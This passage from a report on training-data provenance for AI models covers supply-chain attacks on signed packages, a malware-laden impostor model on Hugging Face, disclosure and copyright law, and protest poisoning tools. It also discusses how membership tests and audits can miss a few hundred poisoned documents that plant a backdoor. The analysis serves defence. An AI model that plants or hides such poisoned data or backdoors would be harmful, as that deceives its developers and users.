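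Microsoft (2026) independently reports that the packages had authentic provenance signatures, and counts 32 affected packages across more than 90 versions. The malware also used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of its victims' other packages. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised account to add the code, though it doesn't mention the attestations. Red Hat removed the packages and, at that stage, had found no sign that they had reached customers' products.

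In both attacks, the attackers controlled what the build service did without breaking the cryptography, so the attestations still correctly identified the service that had produced the packages. npm's attestations meet only SLSA Level 2. The SLSA project argues that the stricter Level 3 would have stopped the TanStack attack, because it requires the build service to isolate builds from each other and keep signing credentials out of their reach.

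Level 3 would probably not have been enough against Miasma, because an isolated build service would still have built whatever was submitted through the employee's account. Accepting only code that a second person had reviewed would have been a better defence. Wiz also lists the temporary branches (separate lines of development) from which the attackers published, so a user who accepted only packages from the project's main branch could have rejected the malicious packages. The same rule would have let the TanStack packages through, since their attestations gave the correct branch.

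Independent rebuilding offers a stronger check. If someone else builds the package from the reviewed source and gets a different result, the published version is suspect. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this automatically, studying 34,005 packages from four software registries. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package after the researchers ignored harmless differences such as timestamps. The main obstacle was finding the exact version of the source code.

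Rebuilding an AI model is far less practical than rebuilding a software package, because retraining is expensive and doesn't reproduce the original model exactly. A user of a signed model therefore relies more heavily on the maker's account of how it was built than a user of signed software does.

### An impostor on Hugging Face

The other failure requires no access to the real developer's systems. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copycat on Hugging Face, posted by an account called Open-OSS. The copycat's page reproduced OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was that it told users to run a program that, on Windows, installed software to steal passwords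 and cryptocurrency.

According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

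HiddenLayer also found six similar malicious pages that another account had uploaded on 24 April under names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In these cases, copying a well-known name or description took almost no effort, and the popularity figures that users might have relied on instead of checking were easy to fake.

If OpenAI signed its models and users insisted on its signature, the copycat would fail the check. But the attacker could sign the malicious files under another identity, and a program that checked only for a valid signature would accept them. So a hub would do better to show who signed a model than to display only a "signed" badge.

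### How many people sign and check?

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company that signs its models. CoSAI reports that every NVIDIA model published in the company's own NGC Catalog has had a signature since March 2025, and NVIDIA describes signing as part of its normal publishing process. So a large company can sign models routinely, but NVIDIA controls both the models and the catalogue. Hugging Face hosts millions of models from uploaders with very different resources, and it is hard to find a figure for the share that are signed.

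Solarin and colleagues found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of software packages had attestations, depending on the registry. Packages with attestations were easier to rebuild, but mostly because projects that use them tend to have more orderly build practices. Users may therefore learn as much about a project's general care from the presence of an attestation as from the information inside it.

A signature is useful only if someone verifies it. In the study of reused Hugging Face models discussed earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the common ways software projects load these models includes a check of their origin. Building that check into the programs that download models would probably help more than asking each user to remember it.

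### Using records to limit the damage

A developer can use provenance records to trust some sources more than others, even without detecting poison. For example, Olmo 3's developers allowed the highest-scoring pages to appear up to seven times in training. If 250 poisoned pages scored that well, they could appear 1,750 times in total. A developer who knew which pages anyone could edit could include each of those only once, and repeat only pages from sources with a known editor. Repeated copies may affect a model less than new examples do, so this limit could reduce the poison's effect by less than sevenfold.

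Records also help once someone finds a bad source. If a developer has stored a hash and an origin for every document, and noted which datasets went into which model, a search can find every affected model. Jewitt and colleagues traced ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labelled images with no declared licence, to 243 models and 1,709 applications. They could do so only because the models' publishers had declared their training data, and the search would miss any undeclared use.

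The developer can then withdraw the source. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive licence its uploader had no right to grant. In 2023, a Danish rights holders' group forced its withdrawal. This made the dataset harder to use in new models, but did not remove what existing models, such as Meta's LLaMA, had already learned from it.

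Good records can reduce the amount of retraining needed, though. If the developer knows when a bad source entered training, it can return to a checkpoint saved before that point and continue without the source. This would avoid little retraining if the source was part of the main pretraining mix, because developers usually shuffle that data and some of the bad documents would appear near the start. If the poisoned data was in a post-training dataset, the developer could keep the pretrained model and repeat only the much smaller final stage.

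## What does copyright compliance add to a model's defences?

Copyright rules help against poisoning mainly by making developers record where their data came from. They do little to keep poisoned text out of a model, because a poisoned page can be lawful to use. They can also deprive developers of some well-edited sources, such as newspapers, many of which refuse to let AI companies train on their work.

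### What developers must publish

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the model's training data. Both copyright duties also apply to suppliers of free and open-source models, who are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements unless their model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

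The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all data used at every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. The supplier must post the summary on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model, which for most open-weight models would include Hugging Face.

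California has a similar law, AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose 12 items. *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, AGORA's archive copy of the text as amended in 2025, gives the full list. The law has no general exemption for open-weight models. It also covers people who substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning, and then offer the result to Californians.

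| Subject | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Websites the developer crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | No separate list |
| Amount of data | One of three very broad ranges | A range or estimate |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what kind of media | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
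| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect refusals and remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Individual documents | Not required | Not required |

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its part of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* notes that it did not change the copyright timetable.

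Suppliers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lets them leave a gap in the summary, with an explanation, if they can't recover the information with reasonable effort. Widely copied open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 date from before the cut-off.

xAI is challenging California's law, arguing that the state is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law stays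 in force in the meantime.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that people need to know how the AI systems they rely on were built. The disclosures so far may not meet that need. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

### Could a summary reveal poisoned data?

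The EU template requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, used in training. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of text, as Olmo 3 was, the threshold would be 177 billion tokens if all the text came from public datasets. That is about 420,000 times the combined length of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

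The threshold is a particular problem for post-training datasets because they are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. A developer could describe a poisoned fine-tuning set in general terms, without naming it, and still comply.

The list of websites covers only pages that the developer crawled or had somebody crawl for it. A developer who uses Common Crawl's archives counts them as a public dataset and only has to name them. An investigator could look up a suspect address in Common Crawl's public index, but would not know whether the page passed the developer's filters.

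Where the list does apply, it may be long. For a crawl the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, which has 33.1 million domains, the top 10% would be 3.3 million domains. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Either way, an attacker can use a site too small to make the list. The European Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used material from an unlisted domain. This could help somebody trace a known bad site, but disclosure is voluntary.

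Regulators won't fill these gaps, because the AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the summary properly but does not examine individual works to see whether the developer trained on them.

The most useful entries for security are probably those that name other models. A developer who trains on AI-generated text must name the model that generated it, if that model is on the market. If that model were later found to pass on unwanted preferences, as in the subliminal-learning experiments, the summaries would show which other models might have inherited them. Someone who modifies a model and becomes its legal supplier must also name the original.

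Most fine-tuned models fall outside this rule, though. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally counts as a new supplier only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

The private records behind a good summary matter more for defence than the summary itself. To fill in the template honestly, a developer has to know which crawlers, datasets and models supplied its data. But to trace a bad source, it needs a record for each document. The law doesn't require this, and a developer could meet its duties with a much rougher inventory.

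### How websites refuse

EU law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information) if they have lawful access to them. Copyright holders can opt out by reserving their rights. For material on the web, they have to do so in a form that software can read, so the form they choose affects whether the opt-out is legally valid.

The most common signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it wants to keep out and the pages they should avoid. It dates from the 1990s and has two weaknesses here. Site owners have to list crawlers by name, so they need to know what each company calls its crawler. They also can't block a crawler for one use and allow it for another, so an owner who blocks Common Crawl to avoid AI training also keeps out researchers who use the archive for something else.

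The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), developed by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, lets a publisher state directly that it reserves its mining rights and link to the terms on which it would grant a licence. The statement can go in a file on the site, in the page's code, or in the information a server sends with the page. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to agree a common vocabulary, so that a site could, for example, accept search engines while refusing AI training.

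A crawler can ignore any of these signals, and those attached to a website don't carry over when someone copies the text elsewhere. If a newspaper refuses AI training and a blog reposts one of its articles, a crawler that visits the blog finds no refusal.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how quickly refusals spread across about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of the domains supplied the most text to at least one dataset, and the team picked the other 10,000 at random from domains that appeared in all three. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

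Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of all tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%, depending on the dataset. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most. By April 2024, sites with nearly 45% of the news text from these large sources had full blocks, up from 3% a year before.

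These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site that blocked only OpenAI counts as restricted. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic, 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A developer who relied on Common Crawl's archives could respect blocks on Common Crawl and still collect text from sites that blocked OpenAI.

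Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or the use of their data. Crawlers generally don't read these terms, and many sites' terms contradicted their robots.txt files. A developer who follows only robots.txt may therefore still break a site's terms.

Later evidence comes from Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss public institutions. Its developers applied sites' January 2025 robots.txt files to crawls going back to 2013, so if a site had recently opted out, its old pages were removed too. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The English figure is close to what Longpre and colleagues forecast, although the two projects used different datasets and counted different crawlers.

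### What the refusals leave behind

Suppose opt-outs remove 8% of the clean text, and nobody who plants poison opts out. The poison rate rises by about 9%, say from 0.001% to 0.00109%, while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. This makes almost no difference for a backdoor with a rare trigger, where the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than the rate.

However, compliance could make false claims about current events more prominent in the training data. If it removes 45% of news text but none of the propaganda sites, those sites' share of the remaining news rises by about 80%, and accurate reports that would have contradicted them are lost. Li and colleagues found that independent broadcasters were blocking AI crawlers while state-controlled outlets stayed in the data, which suggests that something like this is already happening.

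Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, social media and forums, and towards organisations' websites and online shops. Losing forums and social media would close some routes for planted comments, since almost anyone can post there, but the loss of news is harder to justify on security grounds.

A developer could make up for it by licensing text. A direct agreement with a newspaper would provide text from a known editor and a known supplier, probably in a form that both sides could hash and sign. But an open developer may be unable to publish text licensed this way, in which case outsiders can't search it.

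### Can the weights be an illegal copy?

Developers have mostly argued about whether they are allowed to copy works to train a model. Releasing the weights also raises the question of whether the weights file itself contains copies. If it does, everyone who uploads or downloads the file may be copying those works.

In November 2025, an English court rejected a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that Stability AI's open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy". To win on this point, Getty also had to show that Stability had imported the model into Britain or dealt in it there, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. The judge held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", as the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the ruling. By this reasoning, the weights are only the product of patterns learned during training.

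Getty appealed, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026. A win for Getty could mainly burden open release. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version brings the weights into Britain, since the web version runs on servers abroad. Stability could then presumably have avoided liability on this point by not releasing the weights.

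A week after the English ruling, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made the models produce song lyrics. The court decided that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it did not need to know exactly how. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the mining exception covered the copies made while preparing the data but not the memorised lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which lists an appeal as pending.

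The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs at issue, and GEMA entered the same prompts between four and 176 times to get recognisable versions of the songs. The prompts included the lyrics and a style but no melody or rhythm. The judgment is not final, and in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects the repeated prompting to be a central issue on appeal.

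The court also decided that merely offering the model to the public infringed copyright, a finding that Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports as well. If higher courts agree, uploading open weights that contain memorised works could be unlawful even if nobody ever prompts the model to produce them. Suno argued that it met its copyright duties by publishing the summary that the AI Act requires. The court rejected this because the summary is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights and does not replace their permission.

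The American court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not address the question. Authors had sued over the training of Llama, an open-weight model, and the court considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for their books. According to Taylor Wessing, it found little proof that Llama reproduced them.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon either. In a case between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion, which does not bind the court, still treats training as a form of copying and discusses whether the mining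 exception covers it.

Evidence is lacking because provenance is missing, which shows why the risk of lawsuits encourages developers to withhold their training data.

The German rulings give developers a reason to limit memorisation. Apertus's developers limited it by leaving a small share of tokens out of the calculation used to update the model, which makes it harder for the model to memorise long passages word for word. This method probably would not stop a backdoor that needs only a short response. It also weakens one kind of evidence outsiders use to test whether a model was trained on a particular text.

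### The cost of pirated books

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal judge had found that the company stored more than seven million of them. The payment is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total is more than 500 times the estimated cost of the computing used to train Olmo 3's largest model.

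The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. The expensive mistake was therefore getting the files from those sites. A developer can instead buy a printed copy of the same book and scan it.

Buying books could also make a model more secure. Unknown uploaders could have altered the files in a pirate library, whereas a printed copy comes from the publisher and so has a traceable history. Nobody involved in the Anthropic case alleged that the pirated files contained poison, so this benefit is possible but not demonstrated.

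### Models trained on permitted data

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model can be if it learns only from public domain or openly licensed text. They gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books, government documents and wikis. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

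The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar training budgets, so training only on openly licensed text did little to reduce performance at that scale. But developers have moved to much larger datasets since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown that openly licensed text could supply that much without heavy repetition.

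Apertus takes a less strict approach. Its developers used web pages without asking each owner for a licence, but removed those whose owners had refused. This left enough text to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on up to 15 trillion tokens. The models were competitive with other fully open models, though that comparison can't show how removing those pages affected performance.

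Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of honouring opt-outs in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but leaving out the major publishers lowered performance in biomedicine. The loss might be greater for larger models, since they can absorb more of the publishers' specialist material.

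An open licence also doesn't guarantee that the text is trustworthy. Anyone who edits Wikipedia agrees to release the edit under the site's open licence, so a poisoned edit is properly licensed from the moment its author saves it. The permission to use a text and the power to change it belong to different people in many of the sources that developers rely on:

| Source | Usual permission to train | Who can change or add text |
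|---|---|---|
| Old books from an established archive | Public domain | The archive's staff and volunteers |
| US federal government publications | Public domain | Agency staff |
| Newspaper under a direct agreement | Licence from the publisher | The newspaper's staff |
| Wikipedia | Open licence | Almost anyone |
| Public code repositories | Licence chosen by the uploader | Anyone can create a repository |
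| Pirated book collections | None | Unknown uploaders |

A developer who wants both lawful and well-guarded data would favour the sources in the first three rows, but these contain the smallest amounts of informal language, recent discussion and working code. The Common Pile's builders needed wikis and code repositories to make a useful model, and these can still be edited in the ways Carlini and colleagues studied. A licence check won't catch such edits, and the audits of dataset labels found that the licence itself is often wrong.

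### Poisoning as a protest

Some artists and website owners have turned to poisoning because they don't expect developers to respect a refusal. In 2023, Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, which slightly alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Their later tool, Nightshade, is meant to damage the model itself by making it associate a word with the wrong kind of picture.

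In the Nightshade experiments, fewer than 100 altered images corrupted what Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image generator, produced for a chosen word. The damage also spread to related words. As with text, a few examples can have a large effect when they all concern one narrow subject.

The protection has not held up well. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary processing, such as enlarging an image with standard software, considerably weakened Glaze and similar tools. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) identified images treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove much of the alteration.

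LightShed worked because its makers could run the protection tools themselves, compare the treated images with the originals, and train a detector on the differences. A developer facing a secret attack has no such tool to study, so LightShed's accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone could detect an unknown backdoor. LightShed is also a problem for artists, who must publish a picture once and hope that its protection survives every later removal method.

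The faulty code from Poison Fountain passed StarCoder2's filters almost as often as ordinary code. It is harder to deal with than a faint pattern in a picture, which enlarging or compressing the picture can destroy, because no similar treatment repairs a program whose logic is wrong. The developer would have to test the code, or know where it came from and leave it out.

The protest may harm people who did nothing to provoke it. If an open-weight coding model learned such errors, everyone who downloaded it would get them, including hobbyists and public researchers. Supporters can answer that a developer who collects work against its owner's wishes has created the risk.

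Respecting opt-outs should reduce a developer's exposure to false pages planted by site owners. An owner who objects enough to serve such pages has good reason to opt out too, and some traps target crawlers that ignore the opt-out. In 2025, for instance, the internet company Cloudflare introduced a service that leads such crawlers into a maze of machine-generated pages. A crawler that obeys robots.txt would stay out of it. But a developer who buys data or downloads a ready-made dataset depends on how the supplier's crawler behaved.

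## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

An outsider can check whether a model was trained on a particular work, such as a novel, by searching the training data if the developer has published them. If the data are secret, statistical tests can sometimes answer the question. Someone worried about poisoning needs to know whether the developer trained on anything undeclared, which is harder to check. Ruling that out requires records made during training, and researchers have tested practical ways of making these records only on small models. A signature on the model's files cannot be used for either check, because it shows only who released the files.

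### Searching the published data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its makers built an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, the tool goes to where the phrase would fall in the index and compares the phrase with the entries on either side. One lookup from each position in the answer finds the longest exact match that starts there. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about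 450 tokens.

A match shows that a passage was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. A common fact may appear on thousands of pages, and the model might have learned it without any particular one of them. The tool is most useful to a defender after something has gone wrong. If an agent ran a strange command, searching for that command might turn up the documents the model learned it from. But the search starts from an answer, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

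Small changes to the text can also make an exact search miss a match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this on computer code, since a coding model may reproduce a program but rename its variables. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and measured how high each search method ranked the original snippet. A method scores 100% if the original always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

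Their hybrid method first finds 100 snippets whose overall content resembles the fragment, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with it.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace falls behind on longer fragments because they contain more renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many programs share. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the hybrid's scores appear to come from tests that altered only half of the fragments. This probably makes little difference, since the hybrid's average score fell only from 72.6% to 68.6% when the researchers raised the chance of replacing each name from 10% to 60%. The hybrid has not yet searched anything close to a full pretraining set, and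 like OLMoTrace it needs the developer to publish the data.

### Testing for a single text

For most open-weight models, an outsider has the weights but not the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do better on text they have already seen. But some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it.

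Early tests seemed to work well because researchers evaluated them badly. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as examples of training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as examples of unseen text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a program that only counted words, and never consulted the model, caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. A test could therefore score well by recognising an article's age.

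Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from Pythia, whose developers published its checkpoints and the order of its training data. They took a checkpoint from partway through the first pass over the data, then labelled the text the model had already processed as training data and the later text as unseen. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups did not differ in age or style.

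Such tests are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six published tests on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all scored between 0.487 and 0.513. When the tests were set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, the best one caught 1.6% of the training texts on the largest of these models.

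A test that needs far more computation does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 reference models for each test, about half trained with a given text and half without it. They measured how well each group predicted the text, then checked which group the suspect model resembled. They trained more than 4,000 models in all. When the suspect model had made a single pass through its data, as is common in pretraining, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model, with about a billion parameters, was 0.553.

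Training 128 copies of Olmo 3's largest model would cost about $350 million at the earlier estimate of $2.75 million each, so an author or a small company could not afford this test. Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on two passes through half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Pages that a developer repeats, as Olmo 3's developer did with the highest-scoring ones, may therefore be easier to detect. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership tests work markedly better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data.

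If a model reproduces a long text, as Llama did with the RT article, that is stronger evidence that it was trained on the text. It isn't conclusive, because the model may have pieced the text together from quotations and near copies. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which examines tests that prompt a model with part of a text, cites work on models completing passages word for word without explicit training on them.

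### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines signals from many texts, which together may be clear even if the signal from one text is too weak. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) adapted this method to language models. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books would also need similar writing that can't have been in the training data, such as unpublished chapters. An investigator computes several membership scores for passages from both sets and uses some of the passages to learn which scores are informative. The investigator then runs a statistical test on the remaining passages to check whether the scores point to training more strongly for the published books than for the unpublished chapters.

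The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the books. It is valid only if the sole difference between the two sets is whether the developer could have used them. This is hard to arrange. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that even random posts held back from a single author's blog differed measurably from the posts used for training. Unpublished chapters probably differ more, if only because nobody has edited them, and that difference could look like evidence of training.

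Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods on 25 models where they could judge the answers. Only 201 of 335 checks (60%) gave the right result. In the most favourable setting, they used four parts of The Pile, four sizes of Pythia, and genuine unseen text of the same kind:

| Method | What it compares | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | The suspect text and real unseen text | 28 of 32 |
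| Post-hoc dataset inference | The suspect text and imitations written by another model | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | The model's predictions with and without other examples from the dataset in the prompt | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC relies on such examples helping less when the model already knows the dataset. It reported training in all 32 checks, but the model had trained on the text in only half of them. Dataset inference did well here, but it gave false positives when the suspect and comparison texts came from different distributions. Zarzecki and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. At that threshold, even a perfectly designed test could flag one innocent developer in ten.

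A developer who uses only part of a dataset is harder to catch. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version of dataset inference that needs only the model's answers, but acknowledges that it may not work when the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Influence functions start from something the model did and estimate which training examples were responsible. For a training example z and an answer t, the standard estimate is

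I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, and ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change with a small change to each weight. H describes how those rates of change vary as the weights move. The result estimates how much the error on t would change if training had given z slightly more importance. A large negative value means z made the answer more likely.

An influence estimate could in principle find a poisoned document that shares no words with the behaviour it causes, which an exact search can't do. But H has one row and one column per weight, or about 10²¹ entries for a 32-billion-parameter model, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need ∇L(z) for every document they consider. Liu and colleagues call these methods intractable for trillions of training tokens, and OLMoTrace uses shared wording as a rough substitute. Influence estimates also rank only the documents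 the investigator already has.

### Why these tests miss a small addition

Suppose a developer publishes 260 billion tokens of training data but also secretly trains the model on Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. A perfect membership test would correctly confirm that every published document was in the training set. The poisoned documents are such a small share of the total that they would barely change the probabilities the model assigns to the published text. An outsider can't test for the poisoned documents without having copies of them.

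The same problem affects a more elaborate check. Models briefly become better at predicting text they have just trained on, so an investigator with a series of checkpoints can test whether these improvements follow the order of training the developer declared. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out that the declared batches can produce the expected improvements even if the developer trained on other batches in between. In their experiments, this kind of check could not reliably detect added data.

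An auditor could expose the added data by repeating the training run, if the repeat reproduced the original exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to keep small rounding differences between chips from spoiling the comparison. The auditor has to see the data and pay for a second run, but the paper estimates that the method is about 220 times as efficient as one of the cryptographic methods that keep the data secret.

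### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the data (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). A commitment is a short fingerprint, much like a hash, that ties the developer to particular data without disclosing them.

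The developer's software rewrites the arithmetic of each training step as equations between whole numbers, then shows that the developer has values that satisfy them all. The verifier checks randomly chosen combinations of the equations instead of each one, and false values would almost certainly fail. If the equations cover every update from the starting weights to the finished ones, a secret extra batch would produce weights that don't satisfy them.

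Cryptographic proof of training is the strongest evidence available, but it is extremely expensive. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs that took less than a second per update, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews newer systems, including one that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the step trains only a small adapter. At the same ratio, proving the training of Olmo 3's largest model, which used $2.75 million of computing, would cost about $2.75 billion.

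Proofs require so much computation in large part because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one adapter training step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to about 2.9 terabytes of memory, which the software has to process one layer at a time.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of the computation by tying a model to an approved dataset without proving each training step. Its proofs reportedly take under a second to generate. They guarantee only that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. A hospital could use them to show that its records went into a model, but not that nothing else did.

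Another way to save money is to prove only a random sample of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that developers commit to their data, starting weights and model design before training, and publish hashes of intermediate results as it proceeds. An independent device would record the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't fabricate an entire run. An auditor would then pick steps for the developer to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre et al. estimate that the extra work during training would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

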